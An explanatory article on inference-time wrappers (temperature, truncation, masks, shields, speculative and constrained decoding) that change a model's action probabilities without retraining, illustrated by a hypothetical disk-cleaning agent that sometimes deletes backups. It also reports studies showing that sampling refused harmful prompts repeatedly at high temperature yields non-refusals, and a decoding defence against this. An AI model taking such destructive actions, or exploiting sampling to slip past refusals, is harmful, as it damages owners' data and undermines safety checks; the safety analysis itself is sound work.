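# Inference-time wrappers: changing a model's action probabilities without retraining it

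## How a model's probabilities become actions, and where a wrapper acts

An inference-time wrapper is a step between a trained model and the world that changes how likely each action is without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Inference means running a model after training has ended. The temperature setting on a chatbot is a wrapper, and so is a filter that keeps a software agent from running a forbidden command.

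A company might ask an agent, a language model that can run commands on the company's servers, to free disk space. The agent has a 0.10 probability of asking the owner what can be deleted, 0.50 of compressing old logs, 0.30 of deleting old logs and 0.10 of deleting the backups. Over ten independent runs, the chance that it deletes the backups at least once is about 65%. The company may be unable to retrain the model, but it can still put a wrapper between these probabilities and the command that runs.

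### From scores to an action

The four numbers are the agent's policy in that situation. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model the situation is the text so far, and the action is usually a token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The network does not output probabilities directly. It outputs one real number per token, called a logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

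$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$. If the disk agent's logits are 0, 1.61, 1.10 and 0, their exponentials are about 1, 5, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives the four probabilities above. Adding 7 to all four logits would not change these probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Softmax gives every action a nonzero probability because an exponential is never zero.

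*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) splits the step from probabilities to action into two operations, a transformation of the distribution and then one random draw from the result. The draw is like picking a random point on a line of length 1, divided into segments as long as the actions' probabilities. For the disk agent, "ask" covers the segment from 0 to 0.10, a second action runs to 0.60, deleting the old logs runs to 0.90, and deleting the backups takes the rest. If the random number is 0.73, the agent deletes the old logs; if it is 0.95, the agent deletes the backups. In pure sampling, the transformation changes nothing, so the draw uses the model's own distribution. Greedy decoding skips the random draw and always takes the most probable action.

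A language model repeats this for each token, adding each chosen token to the text before choosing the next, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A command that deletes the backups is also a string of tokens, but the disk example treats each command as one action with one probability. This simplification makes no important difference so far.

Game-playing agents work the same way with a shorter list of actions. A Pac-Man player has four moves, and softmax gives each one a probability. A motor's speed, however, can take any value in a range, so the policy is usually a bell curve whose mean and spread the network outputs for each situation. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller of this kind to set the speeds of three air compressors, each either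 stopped or running at 400 to 600 revolutions per minute. A continuous range contains infinitely many speeds, each with a probability density rather than a probability, so a wrapper can't edit them one by one. To combine the controller with an older one, Plisnier and colleagues drew many candidate actions from the new controller, computed each one's density under the old controller, and picked a candidate with probability proportional to that density.

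### What a wrapper does, and what it uses

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) defines an inference-time method as a map from one policy to another, with the weights unchanged. The map takes the base policy, which is the trained model's policy with nothing added, and returns the wrapped policy, whose actions are the ones carried out. It may also take in outside information, such as a list of forbidden commands. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) points out that even greedy decoding fits this definition, as a map to a distribution with all its probability on one token.

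Wrappers differ in the information they use. Some need only the model's own probabilities. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps the k most probable actions and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2, the disk agent would compress the logs with probability 0.625, delete them with probability 0.375, and never ask the owner anything. A mask applies a rule, setting the probability of forbidden actions to zero and rescaling the rest. If each action has an outside score, such as a classifier's estimate of the risk of losing data, a wrapper can shift the probabilities by degrees. The standard method for this is tilting. Other wrappers draw several samples and choose among them. Best-of-n keeps the sample with the highest outside score, while a majority vote over n answers to a maths problem needs no score.

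A single method can combine these techniques. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes reward-augmented decoding, which first cuts the list to the top k tokens and then adds a reward to each remaining logit.

Which of these wrappers an outsider can build depends on their access to the model. Editing a distribution requires seeing it, and Welleck and colleagues note that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold next-token probabilities, partly for security. Often the provider runs the wrapper and the customer controls only one or two sampling settings. Several frontier models now reject anything but the default for these settings, according to Aboulalaâ. Anyone who can pay for finished samples can still choose among them, because that requires only the samples.

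### How far the policy has moved

Suppose the company adds a mask that forbids deleting backups. The other three actions have a combined base probability of 0.90, so the mask divides each of their probabilities by 0.90.

| Action | Base policy | Wrapped policy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner | 0.10 | 0.111 | 1.111 |
| Compress old logs | 0.50 | 0.556 | 1.111 |
| Delete old logs | 0.30 | 0.333 | 1.111 |
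| Delete backups | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The support of a policy is the set of actions it gives nonzero probability. The mask has cut the support from four actions to three. A wrapper that multiplies base probabilities can shrink the support but never enlarge it, since zero times anything is zero.

The likelihood ratio is an action's probability under the wrapped policy divided by its probability under the base policy. All three surviving actions have a ratio of 1.111, so the mask has not changed their relative probabilities, and compressing is still five times as likely as asking.

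KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) condenses the ratios into one number, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the wrapped policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_w(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

with $\pi_w$ for the wrapped policy and $\pi_0$ for the base. Every action that the wrapped agent can take has the ratio 1.111, so the average is just the natural logarithm of 1.111, about 0.105. The number is zero only when the two policies are identical. The order of the two policies matters. Averaged under the base policy instead, with the ratio turned upside down, the divergence is infinite, because the base policy sometimes deletes the backups and the wrapped policy never does.

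KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities change and doesn't account for the actions' consequences. A mask that forbade asking the owner would also remove an action with probability 0.10, so its KL divergence would also be 0.105.

### Changes that come before the probabilities

Three better-known ways of changing a model's behaviour act earlier than a wrapper does. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights. Prompting changes the input, so the same network computes different logits when its instructions include a line about never touching backups. Activation steering changes the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and logits, without changing the weights or the prompt. Turner and colleagues built such an intervention in 2023 from the difference in activations between opposing prompts, according to *Steering Language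 Models Before They Speak* (2026), and others have since refined the method.

In all three cases, the network outputs a distribution that has already been changed. A wrapper starts from the network's base distribution, so anyone running one that edits probabilities can log both the base and edited probabilities at every step. A wrapper can also give a stronger guarantee. A prompt may make deleting the backups very rare, but a mask makes it impossible, at least as a listed action.

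Steering, which changes a model's internal state, can act much like a wrapper when applied near the output layer. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector $u$ to the network's last internal state, just before the layer that turns that state into logits. If that layer multiplies by a matrix $W$, this adds $Wu$ to the logits, and a wrapper that added the same numbers would produce the same policy at that step. But because the vector has a few thousand components and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, steering cannot produce most patterns of change to the logits, in general including the one that best trades reward against KL divergence. It also cannot bring any token's probability to zero, because the shift is finite.

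### Speculative decoding, the wrapper that changes nothing

A new procedure for picking tokens can keep their distribution exactly the same. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) used one in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* to run large models faster, and reported a speed-up of two to three times on T5-XXL, a Google language model. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model then checks them all in a single pass, which takes about as long as producing one token.

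For each proposed token, the check compares the draft model's probability $p$ with the target model's probability $q$. It always accepts the token if $q \geq p$, and otherwise accepts it with probability $q/p$. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens where $q > p$, with probability proportional to $q - p$.

If a draft model gives the disk agent's four options probabilities of 0.10, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05, the check accepts a proposal to compress only five times in seven, which lowers its probability from 0.70 to the target's 0.50. It accepts every other proposal. The remaining 0.20 of probability goes to the two options that fall short of their targets, with 0.15 raising deleting logs to 0.30 and 0.05 raising deleting backups to 0.10. The result is the target policy, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the KL divergence is zero. The same method works for any draft model,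 and a bad one only makes sampling slower.

*Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023), which presents a closely related method, adds that the match holds "within hardware numerics". This qualification matters to anyone who wants identical text. Computers round logits, and the rounding depends on how many tokens go through the network together. In the tests in *Lossless but Not Free* (2026), processing the final tokens of the same context in a batch of five instead of one at a time moved logits by up to about 0.1, even without speculation. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, and after one such change the rest of the text can differ. In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (2026), Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets ran 1,190 prompts through a model that drafts and checks its own tokens, and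 only 45% of the outputs matched the reference token for token.

Rounding, rather than the acceptance rule, seems to cause the differences between drafted and plain decoding. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tested greedy decoding on a small Qwen model. Checking four tokens at a time changed 60% of outputs, but padding changed 68%, and fixing the shape of the forward pass made drafted and plain decoding agree on all 100 prompts. With random sampling, *Lossless but Not Free* detected no difference between the two token distributions over about 9,200 tokens each.

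Loosening the acceptance rule lets the draft model influence the policy. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a tolerance that accepts more draft tokens when the target model is uncertain. With a fixed tolerance of 0.1 and the same replacement rule, the disk agent would compress with probability 0.57 instead of 0.50, and the KL divergence would rise from zero to about 0.011.

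### Where wrappers came from, and why people use them

Temperature is among the oldest of these methods; Welleck and colleagues trace it to work from 1985. Multiplying one policy by another has a separate origin in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues turned a teacher's "right" and "wrong" labels into a second policy, multiplied it by the agent's own and rescaled the result. With constant, correct feedback from a simulated teacher, their agent gained far more on a small version of the game Frogger than rivals that used the labels as rewards or as a bias on action choice. Two of those rivals came from earlier work by Knox and Stone. The agent was still learning, so this was a forerunner of wrappers, which act on a model with fixed weights. Language-model researchers later built a series of decoding methods,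 which *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) lists as Plug and Play Language Models, GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE. DExperts also uses a product, multiplying each token's probability by a power of the ratio between the probabilities that an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model give that token.

The most common reason to use a wrapper is that the model's weights cannot be changed. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that an organisation has already trained and approved when the objective changes. The training data may no longer be available, retraining may cost too much, or any change to the controller may trigger a new round of validation. A wrapper leaves the approved controller unchanged, but the wrapped policy is a new policy that the old approval did not cover. Wrapping also does not reliably help. Across twelve combinations of simulated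 robot and revised goal, the best wrapper beat the unwrapped controller in four, tied in five and lost in three. On a maze task where the controller never succeeded, no wrapper succeeded either.

Users' objectives can also conflict. Takakura and colleagues give a toy case with answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where one user wants 0 and another wants 1. Training on the average of their rewards yields a model that always answers 0.5. If the model instead produces varied answers, a best-of-n step that uses each user's own reward can come close to satisfying both, but it requires generating several answers for every one delivered.

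## Sharpening and cutting the model's own probabilities

The simplest wrappers use only the model's own probabilities. Temperature sharpens or flattens the whole distribution, with greedy choice as the sharpest extreme, and truncation removes the least likely options. Both were designed to improve text, but they also change how often a model refuses a request or takes a dangerous action.

### Temperature and greedy choice

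Temperature divides every logit by a positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\pi_T(a) = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}} = \frac{\pi(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b \pi(b)^{1/T}}$$

The second form gives the same result without the logits. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. At $T = 0.5$ the power is 2, so the disk agent's probabilities of 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.01, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.36, gives 0.028 for asking the owner, 0.694 for compressing old logs, 0.250 for deleting old logs and 0.028 for deleting the backups.

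Temperature changes the ratios between actions but preserves their order. It also preserves the support, because a positive number raised to any power is still positive. Compressing is five times as likely as asking in the base policy, 25 times as likely at temperature 0.5, and 2.2 times as likely at temperature 2. Over ten independent runs, the chance of deleting the backups at least once falls from 65% to 25% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 84% at temperature 2. The chance of asking the owner at least once changes by the same amounts.

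As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most probable action approaches 1. This limit is greedy choice, which software usually uses when the temperature is set to 0. The greedy disk agent always compresses the logs, so its behaviour is the same whether the model gave that action a probability of 0.50 and the runner-up 0.30, or 0.99 and 0.01.

A language model applies these steps to each token in turn, which is not the same as sharpening its distribution over whole responses.

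### Three ways to cut the tail

Truncation addresses a problem that comes from the size of the vocabulary. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of 0.000002, the model still picks one of them a tenth of the time, and all later tokens then build on it. Truncation keeps a set $S$ of the more probable actions, gives the others zero probability, and rescales:

$$\pi_S(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} \pi(b)} \quad \text{for } a \text{ in } S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

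The methods differ in how they choose $S$. Top-k always keeps $k$ actions. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, adds up the probabilities from the most likely action down and stops as soon as the total reaches $p$, so it keeps few actions when the probability is concentrated and many when it is spread out. With $p = 0.75$, the disk agent's running total is 0.50 after compressing and 0.80 after deleting old logs, so top-p keeps those two actions and gives them probabilities 0.625 and 0.375, the same policy as top-k with $k = 2$.

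Nguyen, Baker and colleagues proposed a third rule, min-p, in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024). Min-p multiplies the top action's probability by a base threshold and keeps every action whose probability is at least that product. They recommend a base threshold of 0.05 to 0.1. At 0.1, the disk agent's cut-off is 0.05 and all four actions remain. Raising the base threshold to 0.3 raises the cut-off to 0.15, which leaves the same two actions as top-p at 0.75.

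| Wrapper | Ask the owner | Compress old logs | Delete old logs | Delete backups | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.168 | 0.375 | 0.290 | 0.168 | 0.055 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.694 | 0.250 | 0.028 | 0.111 |
| Top-p at 0.75 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Greedy choice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

All three cuts preserve the ratios between the probabilities of the actions they keep. Top-p also limits how much a single step can change the policy. Because it keeps at least $p$ of the probability, the KL divergence from the original policy can't exceed $\ln(1/p)$, about 0.105 for $p = 0.9$. Top-k has no such limit that holds for every vocabulary. With ten equally likely actions, for example, $k = 2$ removes 80% of the probability. Min-p can remove 90% if one action has a probability of 0.1 and 900 others have 0.001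 each.

Setting top-p to 0.75 stops the disk agent from deleting the backups, but it also stops the agent from asking the owner, because both actions are rare. The mask that forbade only deleting the backups left the agent able to ask, and its KL divergence was 0.105, less than half that of the top-p cut. Using truncation means assuming that improbable actions are bad. That is reasonable for stray words in a sentence, but much less so for an agent's commands, where stopping to check may be unusual and still be right.

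Adjusting the settings of these wrappers can't reliably separate asking from deleting the backups, because the two actions have the same probability and the wrappers use no other information. With top-p at 0.85, the two log actions total only 0.80, so the wrapper keeps one more action. Asking and deleting the backups tie for that place, so whether the agent can consult its owner or destroy the backups depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties. Top-k with $k = 3$ has the same flaw. Min-p avoids it by keeping or removing both actions together.

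The order matters when a system uses both temperature and a cut. If top-p at 0.75 comes first, only the two log actions remain, whatever the temperature. If temperature 2 comes first, the two log actions total only 0.665, which is below the threshold, so the tie for third place matters again.

### The dispute over min-p

Top-p works less well at high temperatures because they move probability into the tail, so top-p has to keep more of the tail to reach its total. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with an unfinished sentence about rainbows whose next word should be "light". The model gives "light" 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. Top-p raises that to just 38.2% and keeps many wrong words. Min-p keeps two candidates, "light" at 80.9% and "sunlight" at 19.1%.

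From such cases and their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that min-p gives better and more varied text than other samplers. Their main benchmark tests used Mistral 7B, a small open model. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems, top-p got 36.1% correct at temperature 0.7 and min-p got 35.2%. At temperature 1.5, top-p fell to 0.7% and min-p to 18.4%. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, min-p scored 24.6% at temperature 3 and top-p scored 0.5%. Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Min-p evidently kept the answers readable at that temperature, but its score is no evidence that it kept them correct.

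The min-p paper also includes a study in which people rated stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity on a scale from 1 to 10. After attention checks, 54 raters remained. The stories were generated at three temperatures, with a strict and a loose setting of each cut. The paper reported that min-p scored consistently and significantly higher than top-p.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the ratings and came to a different conclusion. The original paper had left out the raters' scores for plain sampling with no cut, which made up a third of the data. Its only significance test also pooled all the conditions, including one with top-p at 0.1. That setting is nearly greedy, because it keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of 0.1 or more, and its stories scored only about 2 for diversity.

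Schaeffer and colleagues excluded the strict settings and ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with plain sampling and with top-p on both ratings at each temperature. Min-p was significantly better in five. After a correction for running 12 tests, it was significantly better in only one, the comparison with plain sampling on quality at temperature 3. Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study, which they say reinforces their findings. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p led in that study only under conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere.

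The reanalysis also included a much larger run of GSM8K, which took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. It covered nine models, four samplers, 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, six settings for each kind of cut and three random seeds. Trying more settings gives a sampler more chances at a high score, so Schaeffer and colleagues compared the best score each sampler reached after the same number of tries. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others. When they repeated the run with a different prompt format, min-p did better than the others on two models.

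Much of the disagreement comes from how the samplers are compared. Nguyen and colleagues compare them at a fixed temperature, as a user who wants a high temperature would. Schaeffer and colleagues let each sampler use its best temperature. Top-p fails badly at a fixed high temperature. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, ran Llama 3.1 8B with its default top-p of 0.9, and their detector flagged 70.5% of its outputs as degenerate text at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. They had to switch to another cut that adapts to the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that there is weak evidence that min-p helps at high temperatures. But every sampler does worse there than at ordinary temperatures, where the choice between them makes little difference. Min-p is a sensible choice for someone who needs a high temperature, but the broader claim that it improves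 quality and diversity is not well supported.

### How refusals vary with temperature and seed

A model samples refusals like any other response. Suppose it had only two actions, refusing and one alternative. Under greedy choice, it would always refuse if refusing had probability 0.60 and never refuse if refusing had probability 0.40. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a model more consistent, but it makes the model safer only if the safer response was already more likely.

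Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. When only the seed changed, the average share was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The share rose most for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.1% to 23.6%.

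Greedy choice should give the same answer for every seed, but the rounding differences that also disturb speculative decoding can change the text, and they explain part of the 7.8%. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical texts for only 17.6% of requests at temperature 0. The labelling model also sometimes gave different labels to identical texts, which accounts for at least 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5 appeared to change its decision.

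Many of the changes were also mild. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Copyright requests were the least stable. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label in 89% of them, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. The models' answers seem to vary mostly where the line between acceptable and harmful is unclear.

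Less consistent answers aren't necessarily more compliant. In Larsen's data, full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because some answers had become too incoherent to be useful. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, instead found that unsafe or otherwise failed answers became modestly more common as temperature rose. Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, answered each test prompt 100 times per temperature, and its failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The two studies used different prompts and definitions of failure, so they don't settle whether a higher temperature makes a model more or less compliant.

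Using only a few independent answers per prompt doesn't bias the average failure rate, so Broadwater goes too far in arguing that benchmarks with one to three answers per prompt underestimate it. With so few answers, however, it is hard to tell which prompts fail only occasionally, and the estimates for most prompts settled only after 20 to 50 answers.

Howard and colleagues tested seven models on 2,650 prompts at temperatures up to 2. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy choice and sampled ten responses to each. At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of the samples were still coherent refusals. The risk looks larger for a user who can keep trying. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples rose from 3.2% at temperature 1 to 15.6% at temperature 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 16.9% to 38.2% for Gemma 4 E4B. These figures leave out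 prompts that the model answers under greedy choice but sometimes refuses when sampling, so they do not measure the net change in the refusal rate.

The losses begin in the first few words. With greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 7B gave 91 refusals to one set of harmful prompts, and 87 of them began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of samples on refused prompts differed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those samples no longer matched any known refusal.

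Howard and colleagues use this regularity in a wrapper. The wrapper first generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of refusal openings. If the tokens match one, it continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards them and samples a fresh response at the high temperature, as it would without the check. This raised the average share of refusals kept at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%, and typical response times for the other prompts grew by only 2% to 4%. The wrapper adds no protection when the greedy response complies with a harmful request, and it also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless ones.

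A safety test measures the policy only at the settings used in the test. Benchmarks often use temperature 0, where the disk agent would compress the logs in every trial and pass. The same agent would delete the backups one time in ten if deployed at temperature 1.

### Sharpening a robot's policy

Sharpening can also go wrong by making an unusual action too likely. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. During training, a text marker told the model which actions had worked out better than expected. The trained model can therefore produce actions with or without the "better than expected" marker, $I$, in its input, and a method called classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference:

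$$\hat{\pi}(a) \propto \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid I)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the policy with the marker. Larger values favour the actions that the marker makes more likely, even if they are rare both with and without it. Suppose a marker for fast work changed the disk agent's probabilities to 0.05, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. The probability of deleting the backups rises from 0.10 to 0.15, a factor of 1.5. At $\beta = 5$, the formula multiplies the base probability by $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, and after rescaling, deleting the backups becomes the most likely action, at 0.486. Changing the temperature could not make it the most likely action, because temperature preserves the order of the probabilities.

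For continuous actions such as robot motions, a lower temperature narrows a bell curve around its centre. Guidance between two bell curves of equal width moves the centre without changing the width. With a large enough $\beta$, the new centre lies far beyond both original centres, among motions that were rare in training.

This fits what Amin and colleagues saw. High values of $\beta$ could push the robot's actions towards the boundaries of what the model had learned, and the motions became overly aggressive. They report this as a practical observation, not a measured result. To avoid the problem, they relied mainly on training, where a threshold for each task determines which actions get the marker. They added guidance only where it was useful, at moderate values of $\beta$ such as 1.5 to 2.5.

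## Forbidding actions with masks, grammars and shields

A mask relies on a rule about which actions are acceptable, so unlike temperature and truncation, it can distinguish asking the owner from deleting the backups. The rule may be a list of commands, a grammar, a classifier's threshold or a formal model of the environment.

### A mask conditions on the allowed actions

A mask keeps a set $A$ of allowed actions and rescales their probabilities, as truncation does with the most probable actions. The masked policy $\pi_A$ gives each allowed action its probability under the base policy, conditional on the action being in $A$. Drawing from the base policy repeatedly until an allowed action comes up gives the same distribution.

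The removed probability, $r$, is the total base probability of the blocked actions. A mask multiplies the probability of every allowed action by $1/(1-r)$, so the masked policy's KL divergence from the base policy is $\ln(1/(1-r))$. For the disk agent, $r$ is 0.10, so the divergence is 0.105, as calculated earlier.

No other policy that avoids the forbidden actions is closer to the base policy in KL divergence, as Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, prove. The reason is short. On the allowed actions, the base policy is $(1-r)$ times the masked policy, so any policy $q$ that uses only allowed actions satisfies

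$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_A) + \ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

The second term is the same for every $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ is the masked policy. A mask is therefore the smallest change that obeys the rule, though it may not be the safest.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Provably safe reinforcement learning methods guarantee that an agent never takes an unsafe action, provided that a model of the system is right. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 papers and sorts them by how they handle unsafe actions. Masking prevents the agent from choosing an unsafe action. Replacement lets the agent choose, then swaps an unsafe action for a random safe action or a fixed fail-safe. Projection swaps an unsafe action for the nearest safe one, according to some measure of distance.

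Suppose that asking the owner is the disk agent's fail-safe, and that deleting old logs counts as the action nearest to deleting the backups. The designs then produce different policies from the same rule:

| Design | Ask the owner | Compress old logs | Delete old logs | Delete backups | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Replacement, random | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.108 |
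| Projection | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.115 |
| Replacement, fail-safe | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.139 |

Projection moves all the removed probability to the other deletion. The fail-safe doubles the chance of asking, which is probably what the company would want, but it has the largest KL divergence of the four.

Distance is hard to define for a list of commands but easy for motor speeds, where projection concentrates the removed probability at the edge of the safe range and random replacement spreads it evenly across it. Krasowski and colleagues also propose a mask for continuous actions, which rescales the full range to fit the safe one. If a control runs from 0 to 10 and the safe range is 2 to 8, a choice of 0 becomes 2 and a choice of 4 becomes 4.4. This method changes choices that were already safe, so it isn't conditioning in the sense above. It also works only when the two ranges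 have the same centre.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the designs on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three designs prevented every safety violation, whereas the unprotected agents still had some after training converged. On the drone, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left its optimisation problem without a solution. The survey recommends projection mainly to people who already have a suitable controller.

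These agents learned with the safety layer in place, so the ranking partly reflects how well each design supports training. It may not carry over to a wrapper added to a policy that has already been trained.

### How a shield plans ahead

Whether an action is safe often depends on what can happen afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve, and must never let the tank overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 always flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

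To build a shield, an engineer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "in the next step". The engineer also supplies a simplified model of the environment, which lists everything the tank might do after each action. An algorithm combines the two into a game in which the environment may do anything the model permits, and the controller wins if no rule is ever broken. The algorithm solves the game to find the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in that region.

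For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 95 litres would not immediately break a rule, but the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none could flow out. A mask that blocked only actions with immediately bad results would act too late.

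Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, since every winning state has a safe next move. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions (masking), or afterward, by replacing unsafe choices. The second arrangement works with an already trained policy. However, an agent trained with a shield may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on.

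Both proofs hold only if the environment fits the model. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second, the shield still allows it to be opened at 93 litres, which can bring the level to 102 and overflow the tank. The construction counts any state reached after the environment has departed from the model as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to work in environments that fit the model. A shield that detects such a departure therefore stops blocking actions.

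A model that allows a larger range of inflows would cover more faults but block more actions. Krasowski and colleagues give the extreme example of a car so cautious that it stays at the side of the road forever. They add that sensors must measure the state within known error bounds, and that building this kind of shield takes time exponential in the number of discrete states. Some of the systems they survey run a second monitor, which checks whether the environment behaves as the model predicts.

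A shield for the disk agent would need a heavily simplified model of the disk, perhaps one that tracks only how many intact backups exist. If the old-log folder contained the only copy of one backup and the shield's model did not include this fact, the shield would allow the agent to delete the folder.

### Grammars and the quality of answers

Language-model software uses masks mostly to control format. A program that reads a model's output often expects JSON, a notation with labelled fields inside braces, and can fail if one bracket is missing. At each step, grammar-constrained decoding masks every token that would break the required format. If the disk agent must return an object whose "action" field holds one of three permitted commands, the mask forces the opening brace and the field's name, and the model's probabilities affect only the choice of command. Because each mask conditions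 only the next token, the probabilities of whole outputs can differ from those obtained by conditioning on the complete text fitting the format.

Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reason less accurately when they must answer in a structured format, and many researchers attributed the drop to the mask. Banerjee and colleagues proved in 2025 that a grammar reduces what a model can express if it permits only finitely many outputs and allows no reasoning before the answer.

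*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of the mask from that of the prompt. The study gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in free text, in one of four formats without a mask, or in the same format with a mask. Across six open-weight models, requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone.

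Some losses were much larger than the averages. Qwen3-8B solved 84.0% of the maths problems in free text. Its score was 9.1 points lower when the prompt asked for JSON, and 15.6 points lower when a mask also enforced it. Three newer commercial models lost almost nothing when the prompt asked for a format, and often gained. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59.4 points on maths when a mask enforced XML, although it gained 2.2 when a mask enforced JSON.

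Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that the mask itself is harmless under certain conditions. They fix the prompt and the model's reasoning, and mask only the final answer. If $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$, the probability of the correct answer $Y^*$ becomes

$$\pi_A(Y^*) = \frac{\pi(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

No $Z_t$ exceeds 1, so the probability of a correct answer can't fall. This is the same rescaling that gave the disk agent's factor of 1.111, applied once per token. The proof requires that the mask permits the correct answer and that at least one allowed token has positive probability at every step. Under the proof's definition, a correct answer in the wrong format is wrong. This favours the mask, though a program that has to read the answer would also reject it.

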